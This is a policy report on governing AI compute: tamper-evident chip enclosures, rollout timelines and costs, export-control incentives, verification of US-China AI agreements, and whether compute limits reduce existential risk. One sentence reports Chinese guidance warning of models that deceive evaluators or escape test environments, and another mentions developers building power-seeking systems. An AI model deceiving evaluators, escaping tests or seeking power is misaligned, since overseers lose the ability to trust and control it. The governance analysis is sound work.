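### Showing interference or preventing it

O'Gara and colleagues use four terms for physical protection. A tamper-proof device would defeat every relevant attacker. A tamper-resistant one costs more to break into than some attackers can afford. A tamper-evident one lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has interfered with it. A tamper-respondent one reacts to tampering, for instance by deleting its keys when someone opens the case.

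A tamper-evident case is much easier to build, mainly because it doesn't have to stop an attacker in time. It can be a seal that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a mark. Petrie and Aarne think it probably needs no battery and no way to destroy the chip, and that inspectors could use methods from nuclear material monitoring, such as seals and constant video. Most data centres already have the cameras.

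Inspections can also work with unreliable seals. Suppose an owner secretly opens 1,000 of 100,000 cases, and inspectors notice a broken seal only half the time. Each random inspection then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the owner, and 300 inspections have a 78% chance. If the owner opens 5,000 cases to get enough chips for a forbidden training run, the chance is above 99.9%.

To prevent the interference, the case has to detect an attack and react before the attacker reaches anything important, perhaps within milliseconds. Designers have suggested lining the case with a fine electrical mesh, or filling it with radio waves whose echoes change when somebody makes a hole. The chip could then delete the key it needs to start, blow internal fuses or physically destroy itself. These defences need power throughout the chip's life, including during shipping.

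False alarms could already interrupt training, and here they would also destroy chips. If each case had one false alarm every ten years, an operator would lose a tenth of its chips each year, or $50 million worth for 20,000 chips at $25,000 each. Cutting the annual loss to 1% would require no more than one false alarm per case per century.

An approach between the two uses sensors to derive a secret key from the small manufacturing variations that make each case different. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. Opening the case changes the measurements and so destroys the key, without needing a battery. However, the chip can still run if it doesn't need the key. Designers could use the key to lock the firmware, but the protection would last only until an insider leaked an unlocked copy. Working out the key may also take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without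 extra sensors.

Enclosures that respond to tampering already exist. A US government standard, FIPS 140, grades security processors on four levels, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found four devices at the top level, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them. But the manufacturers publish little about how the protection works, probably because it depends partly on secrecy, whereas a governance mechanism would need a design open enough for a suspicious owner to check. The devices also produce far less heat than an AI chip, and adapting them would require research of its own.

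CNAS recommends starting with licensing firmware on exported chips, then making chips tamper-evident, and leaving full protection against tampering for later generations. This order suits chips that a regulator can inspect in person, but smuggled chips need protection that prevents tampering, which doesn't yet exist for AI chips.

### How long would it take?

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequately protected mechanisms. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to spread, for a total of about five and a half to eight years. For FlexHEG built into new chips, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced work. Their total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.

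These ranges agree, but they aren't independent. Ansari took both numbers from the CNAS report, and Onni Aarne helped write both that report and the FlexHEG one. All the ranges also count from the day a chip company begins serious work, which hasn't happened yet for most of these mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but it won't be, because 2027 is a few weeks away and no device is finished.

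The second part of the wait, the time until new chips outnumber old ones, is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Suppose the stock is 100 units when the first protected chips go on sale, and that it multiplies by 2.5 each year. Nvidia's Blackwell chips took about a year to displace most sales of the H100 and H200, so assume that the protected share of sales rises steadily from zero to 100% over twelve months. At the end of that year the stock is 250 units, of which about 86 are protected. The other 164 are unprotected, and no more of that kind are sold. Protected chips therefore become the majority when the stock passes 328 units, after about 16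 months, and reach nine-tenths when it passes 1,640, after about three years.

The same calculation with other growth rates, ignoring chips that wear out, gives:

| Growth in the world's stock | Protected chips are half of all compute after | Nine-tenths after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times a year | 14 months | 2.6 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 16 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 times a year | 18 months | 3.9 years |
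| Annual sales stay flat at the level reached under 2.5-fold growth | 2.7 years | 20 years |

So fast growth helps here, though it makes AI harder to govern in other ways. The halfway point barely depends on whether the stock doubles or triples each year, but the last unprotected chips would matter for decades if sales stopped growing and nobody retired them. In practice, owners do retire old chips. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last around three years, and they see an advantage in this short lifespan because each new generation can fix flaws that attackers found in the previous one.

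If design work takes one to four years, protected chips would make up half of all compute about two to five years after companies start, and nine-tenths after four to seven years. The leading developers would reach these shares sooner. OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million during 2025, so more than three-quarters of its year-end compute was new.

The weak assumption is that every manufacturer takes part. If only Nvidia took part and it kept supplying 62.5% of new computing power, as it did in the spring of 2026, protected chips would take about two years and four months to become the majority and could never exceed 62.5%. Huawei has no reason to cooperate with an American scheme. Rohlf argues that there is "no protection at all" unless every chip covered by the export controls has the mechanism, because an adversary will choose chips without it. That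 is too strong while unrestricted chips are scarce and expensive in China, but it will become more accurate as Chinese production grows.

Protecting a majority of chips is also not enough for some purposes. About 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed can do 10^26 FLOP. If companies began work at the start of 2027 and needed two years, and growth continued at 2.5 times a year, they would have sold the equivalent of about 300 million H100s without protection by the time they finished. One in ten thousand of those would be enough for the run. Someone hiding a single training run will therefore have old chips to use for a long time, though the largest runs will increasingly need more computing power than a small hoard can provide.

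Firmware updates are the only quick way to add these mechanisms to chips already sold, and they depend on the owners' cooperation. A US regulator could reach 71% of the world's AI compute through five American companies. The other 29% came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and some of it belongs to the owners who would worry a regulator most.

Ansari argues that governments can impose these features only while a few companies in friendly countries make all the best chips. The paper estimates that this advantage will fade by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one. Work that began in 2027 and took five and a half to eight years would finish between 2032 and 2035. The 2032 and 2036 dates are rough guesses about Chinese industry and distributed training, so how closely they match the completion dates shouldn't carry much weight. Still, waiting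 seems harmful under almost any version of these estimates.

### What it would cost

Nobody has a reliable price for these mechanisms because nobody has designed the finished product. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if top leaders really wanted it.

Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, so even mechanisms that added only 1% to 2% would cost roughly $10 billion to $20 billion that year. Longview's call for research on hardware-enabled mechanisms offered at most $10 million. Spending far more on research would be worth it if that lowered the eventual cost by even a fraction of a percentage point.

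A mechanism's location affects its price and security. Circuits on the AI chip itself are harder to interfere with, but they take up space that could hold more computing units. A separate part leaves that space free and may work with several manufacturers' chips, but an owner can detach it more easily, so it needs a better protective case. Firmware costs almost nothing per chip but is the easiest to break.

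Security requirements can also make a design larger than first estimated. Petrie's security blocks are meant to take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for the defences that payment cards need, and thinks the proposals leave out much of the area, power and design effort required. This looks more like a correction than a fatal objection, because blocks four times as large would still take up only 2% of the chip.

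### Privacy and the Clipper chip

Skeptics of these mechanisms usually cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s component that would have given US officials access to voice messages but never caught on. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) compares it with Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in iPhones. Both are locked components that hold keys and enforce rules the user can't change. Customers accept Apple's because it protects their data and makes a stolen phone less useful, whereas the Clipper chip offered encryption with a back door to buyers who could get encryption without one.

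Most of the mechanisms proposed for AI chips don't need a back door of this kind. A location check discloses roughly where a chip is, and a licence needs to disclose only that the owner wants to keep using the chip. FlexHEG comes closest to the Clipper chip in its access to data. Its processor reads the data going in and out, so owners would have to trust that it releases only the agreed statement.

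O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could protect privacy by enforcing rules themselves, since a chip that blocks forbidden work would not need to report it. But the regulator may still be able to stop an owner's work, which for a hospital or a foreign government could be worse than being watched. CNAS says that licences need not let anyone turn off chips at will, but refusing to renew a licence would have the same effect a little later.

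Governments would have to accept the same discomfort. O'Gara and colleagues note that the mechanisms would presumably have to cover military chips too, where a leak would do the most damage.

### Giving chip companies a reason

Chip companies have some reasons of their own to build the underlying hardware. AI developers want better protection for their models' weights, and the same locked keys and sealed cases would provide it. A manufacturer might also want to enforce its terms of sale. Nvidia, for example, forbids using its cheaper gaming chips in data centres, and some customers have ignored this.

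None of that would persuade a company to add a kill switch. Nvidia called kill switches a gift to hackers, and a company that has to sell in dozens of countries can't be expected to add one voluntarily. A government could order companies to add them, or offer easier exports in return.

BIS showed interest in the second approach in October 2023. It asked for ideas for hardware that would limit the training of large models, and said it might exempt chips with such hardware from some controls. CNAS recommended in 2024 that the Commerce Department list the features that would exempt a chip from new restrictions. For instance, a chip with secure location checks might get a licence for the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam almost automatically, while one without them would probably be refused.

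Tao Burga, who co-wrote that paper, drafted rules in the 2025 proposal published by rebuilding.tech. Burga wanted to cut the diffusion rule's licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s a year per company to 200 in places with a high risk of smuggling, and keep the higher limit only for chips with a "High Security" certificate. To earn the certificate, a manufacturer would have to show that officials could check which country a chip was in, or that the chip would become much less useful if misused. Either way, the protection would have to resist or reveal tampering, and the cost to an attacker would have to rise with the number of chips, which is close to Rohlf's test.

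With the lower limit, a smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips would need 50 front companies instead of six. Front companies cost only a few thousand dollars each, so the extra expense is trivial next to $250 million of chips, but officials would have 50 chances to notice something odd rather than six.

The scheme only tightens the rules, so if somebody later broke the certified protection, smugglers would be no better off than under the existing limit. Burga would not use certificates to justify sales to China or Russia, whose governments have the means to defeat the protection.

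Burga also notes that BIS might hesitate because specifications are hard to write for features that don't exist yet, and because it has little capacity to test them and is short of money and staff. The proposed answer is for BIS to set goals and make the companies prove that they have met them. BIS staff would still have to judge the proof, and a company selling chips has a strong incentive to make its tests look good. The public prize CNAS suggests for breaking the security of today's chips would help, because it would reward people for finding flaws.

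One precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. The large cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard. But good encryption was already mature by 2016. Location checks may be similarly mature now, while tamper-proof cases for AI chips are far from it. Burga likewise thinks an outright requirement would be reasonable for location checks but premature for most other features. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would impose roughly such a requirement for location checks.

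The diffusion rule has gone, so Burga's numbers would have to be applied through a new rule. The offer has also lost some of its appeal. The reported conditions for selling H200s to China include no security feature on the chip, which shows manufacturers that they can win access by lobbying. Nvidia also says other customers are waiting for any chips it can't sell to China. While that lasts, permission to sell in more countries is worth little to Nvidia, and a legal requirement is likely to work faster.

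## Could rival states check each other's compliance with an AI agreement?

The Chinese government may not trust a feature that American law requires Nvidia to add to its chips. A treaty on large-scale AI would need checks that work even when the government being checked owns the data centre, employs the staff and perhaps oversaw the design of the chips. The main studies conclude that rival states could build such checks for very large training runs within several years, although few would work today. The hardest task is finding chips that a government has hidden, and it gets harder as dangerous models need fewer chips.

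### What there is to verify

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and each gives the other a confidential list of its large clusters and the work they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the checking into four tasks. Each state has to confirm that the other's chips did the listed work, that this work followed the rules, that the listed clusters had no time left for another big job, and that no large cluster is missing from the list.

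A government that wants to cheat will choose the method its rival is least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false entries but only 30% of hidden clusters, the government will hide a cluster and have about a 30% chance of being caught.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) similarly sorts the measures in eight proposed schemes by whether they keep monitored chips within the rules, ensure that new chips go from the factory to a monitored site, or find old chips that a government never declared. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include satellites. But the proposals concentrate on chips that inspectors can already reach. The taxonomy also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

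### Why one government's proof may not convince another

Washington only has to trust American-designed chips to enforce its export controls. A treaty would also cover data centres full of Huawei chips, so American officials would have to rely on Huawei's security features and Chinese officials on Nvidia's. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A government that had planted a flaw in a chip might therefore be able to forge the chip's signed reports.

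The state under inspection fears that the inspectors' equipment will copy its models or sabotage its machines. A device that collects more information therefore gives the inspectors better evidence but also poses a greater threat to the inspected state.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest ways for rivals to share one design of FlexHEG, the sealed processor that checks an AI chip's work. Citing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, they think the safest answer is a new design in which engineers from both sides justify every choice to each other. If that fails, each bloc could build its own processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors gave matching results. Neither bloc could then use a back door alone, but either could lock the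 other's chips by making its own processor disagree, which is close to the kill switch that buyers fear.

Someone also has to monitor the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random one in every thousand finished devices. This would catch a saboteur who slipped in 1,000 altered devices about 63% of the time, but one who slipped in 100 only about 10% of the time. Although 100 altered devices are far too few for a forbidden training run, a single one may be enough to steal a model.

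### Where the evidence would come from

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks by itself. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices in the data centre, either taps on the network or sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Other schemes add inspectors and records of who holds each chip. Only one of these sources of evidence requires changes to the AI chips themselves:

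| Source of evidence | What it could show | Does it need different AI chips? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chip | Which code and data the chip used | Probably, to convince a rival state |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | No, but the best versions need redesigned networking parts |
| Power and other sensors | Whether the chips did more work than declared | No |
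| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether declared chips are present and untouched | No |
| Chip records, from the factory onwards | How many chips exist and who holds them | No |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | No |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any kind of violation | No |

The built-in features offer the closest view of what a chip is doing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a hostile state. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing the equivalent of 20 million H100s sold by the end of 2025 would cost $600 billion at the same price.

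The Oxford group also prefers separate devices in the near term. Inspectors could understand a simple device made in an older chip factory much better than an AI chip, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months. That seems optimistic for a worldwide system, because Baker and colleagues expect that precise monitoring might need one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

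The Oxford scheme adds a neutral data centre that both states build and guard. While a model trains, hardware in the ordinary data centre records fingerprints of the data, much like the hashes in Shavit's scheme. The owner later sends the encrypted data to the neutral site, where computers confirm that it matches the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the result, so neither state sees the other's model or test questions. One version relies on the protected computing mode that some AI chips already have, and the other on new networking hardware.

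Harack and colleagues deliberately make several pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train across many small sites with little loss. Even so, they conclude that states could verify rules for computation in data centres after five years of serious effort, though not now. MIRI's survey of November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, puts more weight on physical access. If governments let them in, inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, without better hardware. The survey also favours fixed sets of perhaps 128 chips, which would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

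Sensors may not be precise enough to rule out a forbidden training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 69 million of them at 40% of peak speed. An 8% error in the inspectors' estimate of the cluster's work would be enough to hide such a run. For a state with a million H100s, a 0.8% error would be enough. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter much, and that fewer agreements will meet this condition as the world's stock of chips grows.

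### How a hidden cluster might come to light

A state that wanted to break the 10^26 FLOP cap in secret would need a little over three months with 30,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. If it used a declared cluster and listed the work as serving customers, network taps should reveal the heavy traffic of training, and inspectors who reran a sample of the declared jobs should find that the results don't match. To avoid detection, the state could build a secret cluster instead.

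A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would first need chips. If the treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, 30,000 missing ones would be hard to explain, so the state would rather use chips it bought before the treaty began. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would still be unaccounted for after more work, which is enough for more than thirty clusters of 30,000 chips.

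A state secretly breaking the agreement would also need a building for its chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers of a kind rarely seen on a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in a test, software for finding data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four sites are a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but there is a sound physical reason why smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same rooftop chillers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

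The state's 30,000 chips draw at least 30 megawatts, so a satellite could spot an ordinary building that held them. The state could hide them underground or in a factory that already has cooling towers and a large electricity supply. It could also split them among ten sites of 3 megawatts each and accept slower training. Satellites would probably not detect any one of these sites, but the number of missing chips would be the same. This is partly why MIRI's researchers prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

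A secret AI project would need people, any of whom might report it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project, there would be a 95% chance that somebody did. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. A security service would lower the odds further by choosing loyal people and watching them. This could weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, so the two checks aren't fully independent. As AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about the project.

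If chip records do show a gap, the government might say that the missing chips burned in a warehouse fire. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and suggest that both states could agree never to renew those chips' licences. That would work only if the chips already enforced licences, which these old ones don't. The rival could still ask for an inspection or demand a pause at declared sites, but it would never be sure what had happened to the chips.

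A lower cap would make violations much harder to detect. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include outright limits ranging from 10^27 FLOP down to 10^24. A hundred H100s, few enough to fit in a shipping container, could reach 10^24 in about 290 days. The strictest proposal, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher of MIRI and colleagues, would therefore require monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100s. Chip records and inspections could still cover such small groups at a higher cost, but satellites and electricity records couldn't.

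### What carries over from nuclear inspection

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo credits verification technology with making nuclear cooperation possible and thinks it could do the same for AI. Amodo builds prototypes of such tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but an AI agency could use much of the nuclear method, including all of the following practices. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks states to declare their nuclear material and facilities, then checks the declarations with inspections, cameras and seals. It visits plants during construction to look for hidden rooms. It often learns about secret sites from national intelligence agencies, and it refers violations to the UN Security Council instead of punishing them itself.

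The number of sites is also similar, at least if only large data centres are counted. The IAEA applies safeguards at roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, and makes more than 2,000 inspections a year with fewer than 300 inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which the people who made it thought was probably too low. Above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power a hundred H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. An agency the size of the IAEA might be able to inspect the large sites, but not all the small ones.

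Arms control between Washington and Moscow needed far fewer visits. The New START treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, because it limited warheads, missiles and bombers, and satellites could count most missile silos and bombers. AI inspectors have to count chips and also learn something about the computation, which is what the owner most wants to keep secret. A nuclear inspector who weighs a container of uranium learns little that would help anyone build a better reactor, but an AI inspector who copied a model's weights would have the finished product.

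A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium now as it did decades ago, but developers need less compute each year to build an AI system of a given ability, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time. Baker and colleagues conclude that no treaty could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They propose using verification to monitor the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up.

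Nuclear inspectors also had decades to improve their methods, partly by learning how states had fooled them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which a team tries to evade a proposed AI inspection system. None of the four main studies reports such an exercise on a full scheme, so their conclusions rest mostly on argument.

### Would either side want to cheat?

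Even a reliable treaty can collapse if one side expects to gain by leaving. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model from game theory. Two states either keep an agreement or race to build the most powerful AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe that harms both. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If there is no catastrophe, the state that cheats first wins with probability q. Cheating is then worth less than staying when

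W × (1 − p) × q < 1

The paper suggests that states might value winning (W) at no more than 1.5, and puts the risk of catastrophe (p) at 10% or more. The second figure comes partly from a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With W at 1.5 and p at 0.1, the agreement holds as long as the first cheat's chance of winning (q) is below 0.74, or odds of nearly three to one. If inspectors catch violations quickly, the rival can respond quickly, and q should stay close to one half.

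The result depends heavily on W, the value of winning, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If W is 2, the limit on q falls to 0.56, little better than a coin toss. A government that expects AI to decide who dominates the next century might well value winning even more.

They also concede that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by an uncontrolled AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, with the other numbers unchanged, the limit on q falls from 0.74 to 0.61. If losing is worth 0.5 and winning is worth 2, a state does better by cheating even at 50-50 odds.

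The leading state has the most reason to stay out of a treaty. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still sign, but if winning is worth 1.5 (W) and the risk of catastrophe is 10% (p), racing is worth 1.08 and the treaty only 1. The state would sign only if it thought that risk was above about 17%, or if the other side offered it something extra. The model is most useful for identifying what would have to change, mainly how dangerous governments believe a race to be and how fast they could detect cheating.

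It also gives a reason to prefer treaties that only verify compliance. If chips automatically enforced the rules, a state that secretly found a way around them would have a long lead, because its rival's chips would stay locked. Under a verification treaty, both sides could withdraw immediately, which keeps the advantage of cheating small but could also start a race as soon as the treaty broke down.

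### Positions in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, but the public accounts of their agreements include no inspections. In September 2026 they announced a direct channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin doubt that either government could yet supply the information the channel would need, because leading companies in both countries don't currently provide it. They also write that binding, verifiable agreements will take a long time.

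In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should make the major decisions in military uses of AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. This promise is also among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI weapons as only slightly verifiable today and still of limited verifiability after five years of effort.

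At home, the Trump administration relies mainly on companies to check themselves. Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which says that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies objects that nothing in the accord compels the signatories to do so. If the American government can't require audits of its own companies, it would struggle to promise Beijing that those audits will happen.

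Chinese regulators have more power over companies. They can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express). But the binding rules apply only to companies that offer a public service, so a model that a laboratory kept for its own use could fall outside them. They also give outside evaluators no continuing role during training, when a treaty on training would most need one. Newer Chinese guidance warns of models that deceive evaluators or escape their test environments, but it isn't legally binding.

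Scholars from China and the West have started to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues argue that verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders. Their work begins to fill the gap left by the workshops, where almost nobody represented a Chinese institution.

Britain's contribution to verification has been mainly technical. Its research agency ARIA funded the FlexHEG studies, and its AI Security Institute helped run the 2024 trial of private model testing. Lee and Hedlin put the institute's annual budget at almost $90 million, six times that of its American counterpart. That could make Britain useful to an inspection agency, but Chinese officials would have good reason not to accept a close American ally as the neutral party.

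## Would governing compute lower the existential risk from AI?

Limits on compute could probably delay the most powerful AI systems by somewhere between several months and a few years. Whether a delay would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, depends mostly on what developers and governments did with the time. The argument for limits has four steps:

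1. A system that could cause an existential catastrophe takes a very large amount of compute to build.
2. Governments can detect and limit computing on that scale.
3. Limits would buy time, or let rivals agree to slow down together.
4. People would use the time to make advanced AI safe.

### Who makes the argument

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop all training runs above an agreed size worldwide. It would combine locks in the chips, a worldwide registry of chips and their users, and legal controls on exports and production. They chose compute as the trigger because evaluators can only test a model for dangers that somebody has already imagined, while regulators can apply a compute limit before a dangerous model exists.

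*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the MIRI draft treaty that would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The paper argues that a compute cap alone would not be enough, because research could let developers do more with less compute.

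Other people want compute rules only for visibility. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. As Ryan (2026) explains in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Amodei wanted outside testers to examine every powerful model above a compute threshold, and governments to be able to block the ones that failed. Under this plan, compute only has to be a rough guide to which models deserve a closer look, and the plan doesn't depend on a cap holding for years.

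The 2024 workshops didn't test the four steps. RAND's group was concerned with national security and with enforcing export controls. O'Gara and colleagues call misuse, weaponisation and the disruption of strategic stability "the clearest and most immediate risks", and treat loss of control as a more distant one. They say it could happen if companies and armies hand decisions to AI systems to keep up with their competitors, or if developers accidentally build systems that seek power. But they give this as one of several reasons to study chips, and don't work out how much compute such a system would need or what a delay would achieve. Their technical findings are almost entirely about whether governments could limit computing.

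### The calls to slow down in 2026

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that the employees had asked the US government in an open letter to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

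*How to pace the US frontier*, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project spent most of a week on, turns the request into rules. The simplest rule would make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which amounts to a pause because it leaves nothing for training. A looser version would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code, so a company that used the safety share to improve its products would pay for work that benefits its competitors.

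These rules need no new chips. Auditors with the same access as employees would check where the compute went, and the group thinks the government could start almost immediately.

But 5% is a lot of compute for a large company. Five per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 85,000 H100s, which could do 10^26 FLOP in 34 days at 40% of peak speed. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the 5% share would match its entire 2025 stock in a little over three years. The share would therefore have to shrink over time, and the AI Futures Project wants the government to adjust the shares after testing what the models can do.

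Amodei has moved away from using compute as the trigger for limits on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers limits based on what a model can do to caps on compute. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. His plan still covers compute, mainly to keep it from China through export controls and limits on renting chips abroad.

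### How fast the compute requirement falls

Dangerous systems may need a lot of compute now, but better algorithms and better data reduce the requirement each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present ability after

t = ln 100 / ln g

years. At threefold a year this takes 4.2 years, and at tenfold it takes 2.

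For some time, the usual estimate was that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell threefold each year, based on a study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses this rate to estimate that a training run that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 by 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

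More recent estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviews the published figures and guesses that the compute requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. His estimate includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which the older studies mostly missed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has one of the highest estimates, though it gives about 20 as an overall guess. One of the lowest is 1.6, which Gundlach obtained in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* by holding the training data and model size fixed.

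| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach, algorithms alone | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| Study of 2012–2023 models | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| Epoch AI, 80% range | 2- to 50-fold | 6.6 to 1.2 years |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) uses a newer figure of about 2.5-fold a year, but this combines three estimates about training with one about the cost of running a finished model. In that paper, the running cost falls about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price customers pay for a given level of performance falls faster still, by 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because hardware gets cheaper and sellers compete. Such prices indicate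 how many people can afford to use a dangerous model that already exists, but not who could train one.

The best current guess is that the compute needed to train a model with given abilities falls tenfold a year, though Ho says his answer might change from one day to the next. At that rate, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 within two years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Inspectors would go from looking for sites that draw 30 megawatts to looking for clusters that fit in a shipping container.

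Because a fixed threshold would soon be out of date, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. But the panel could react only after somebody had built the more efficient model, so each change would come a little late. They also suggest a large safety margin, because such tests are still imprecise.

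One good reply to the worry about catching up is that small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 in small training runs. Together with others from the literature, these innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole period. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the larger gain to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and its training data, both of which work much better at larger scale. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need eleven years to catch up.

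This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and a developer with a hundredth of the compute used for a 10^27 FLOP run still has 10^25 FLOP. Such a developer is small only compared with the leaders, and probably gets most of the gains that come with scale.

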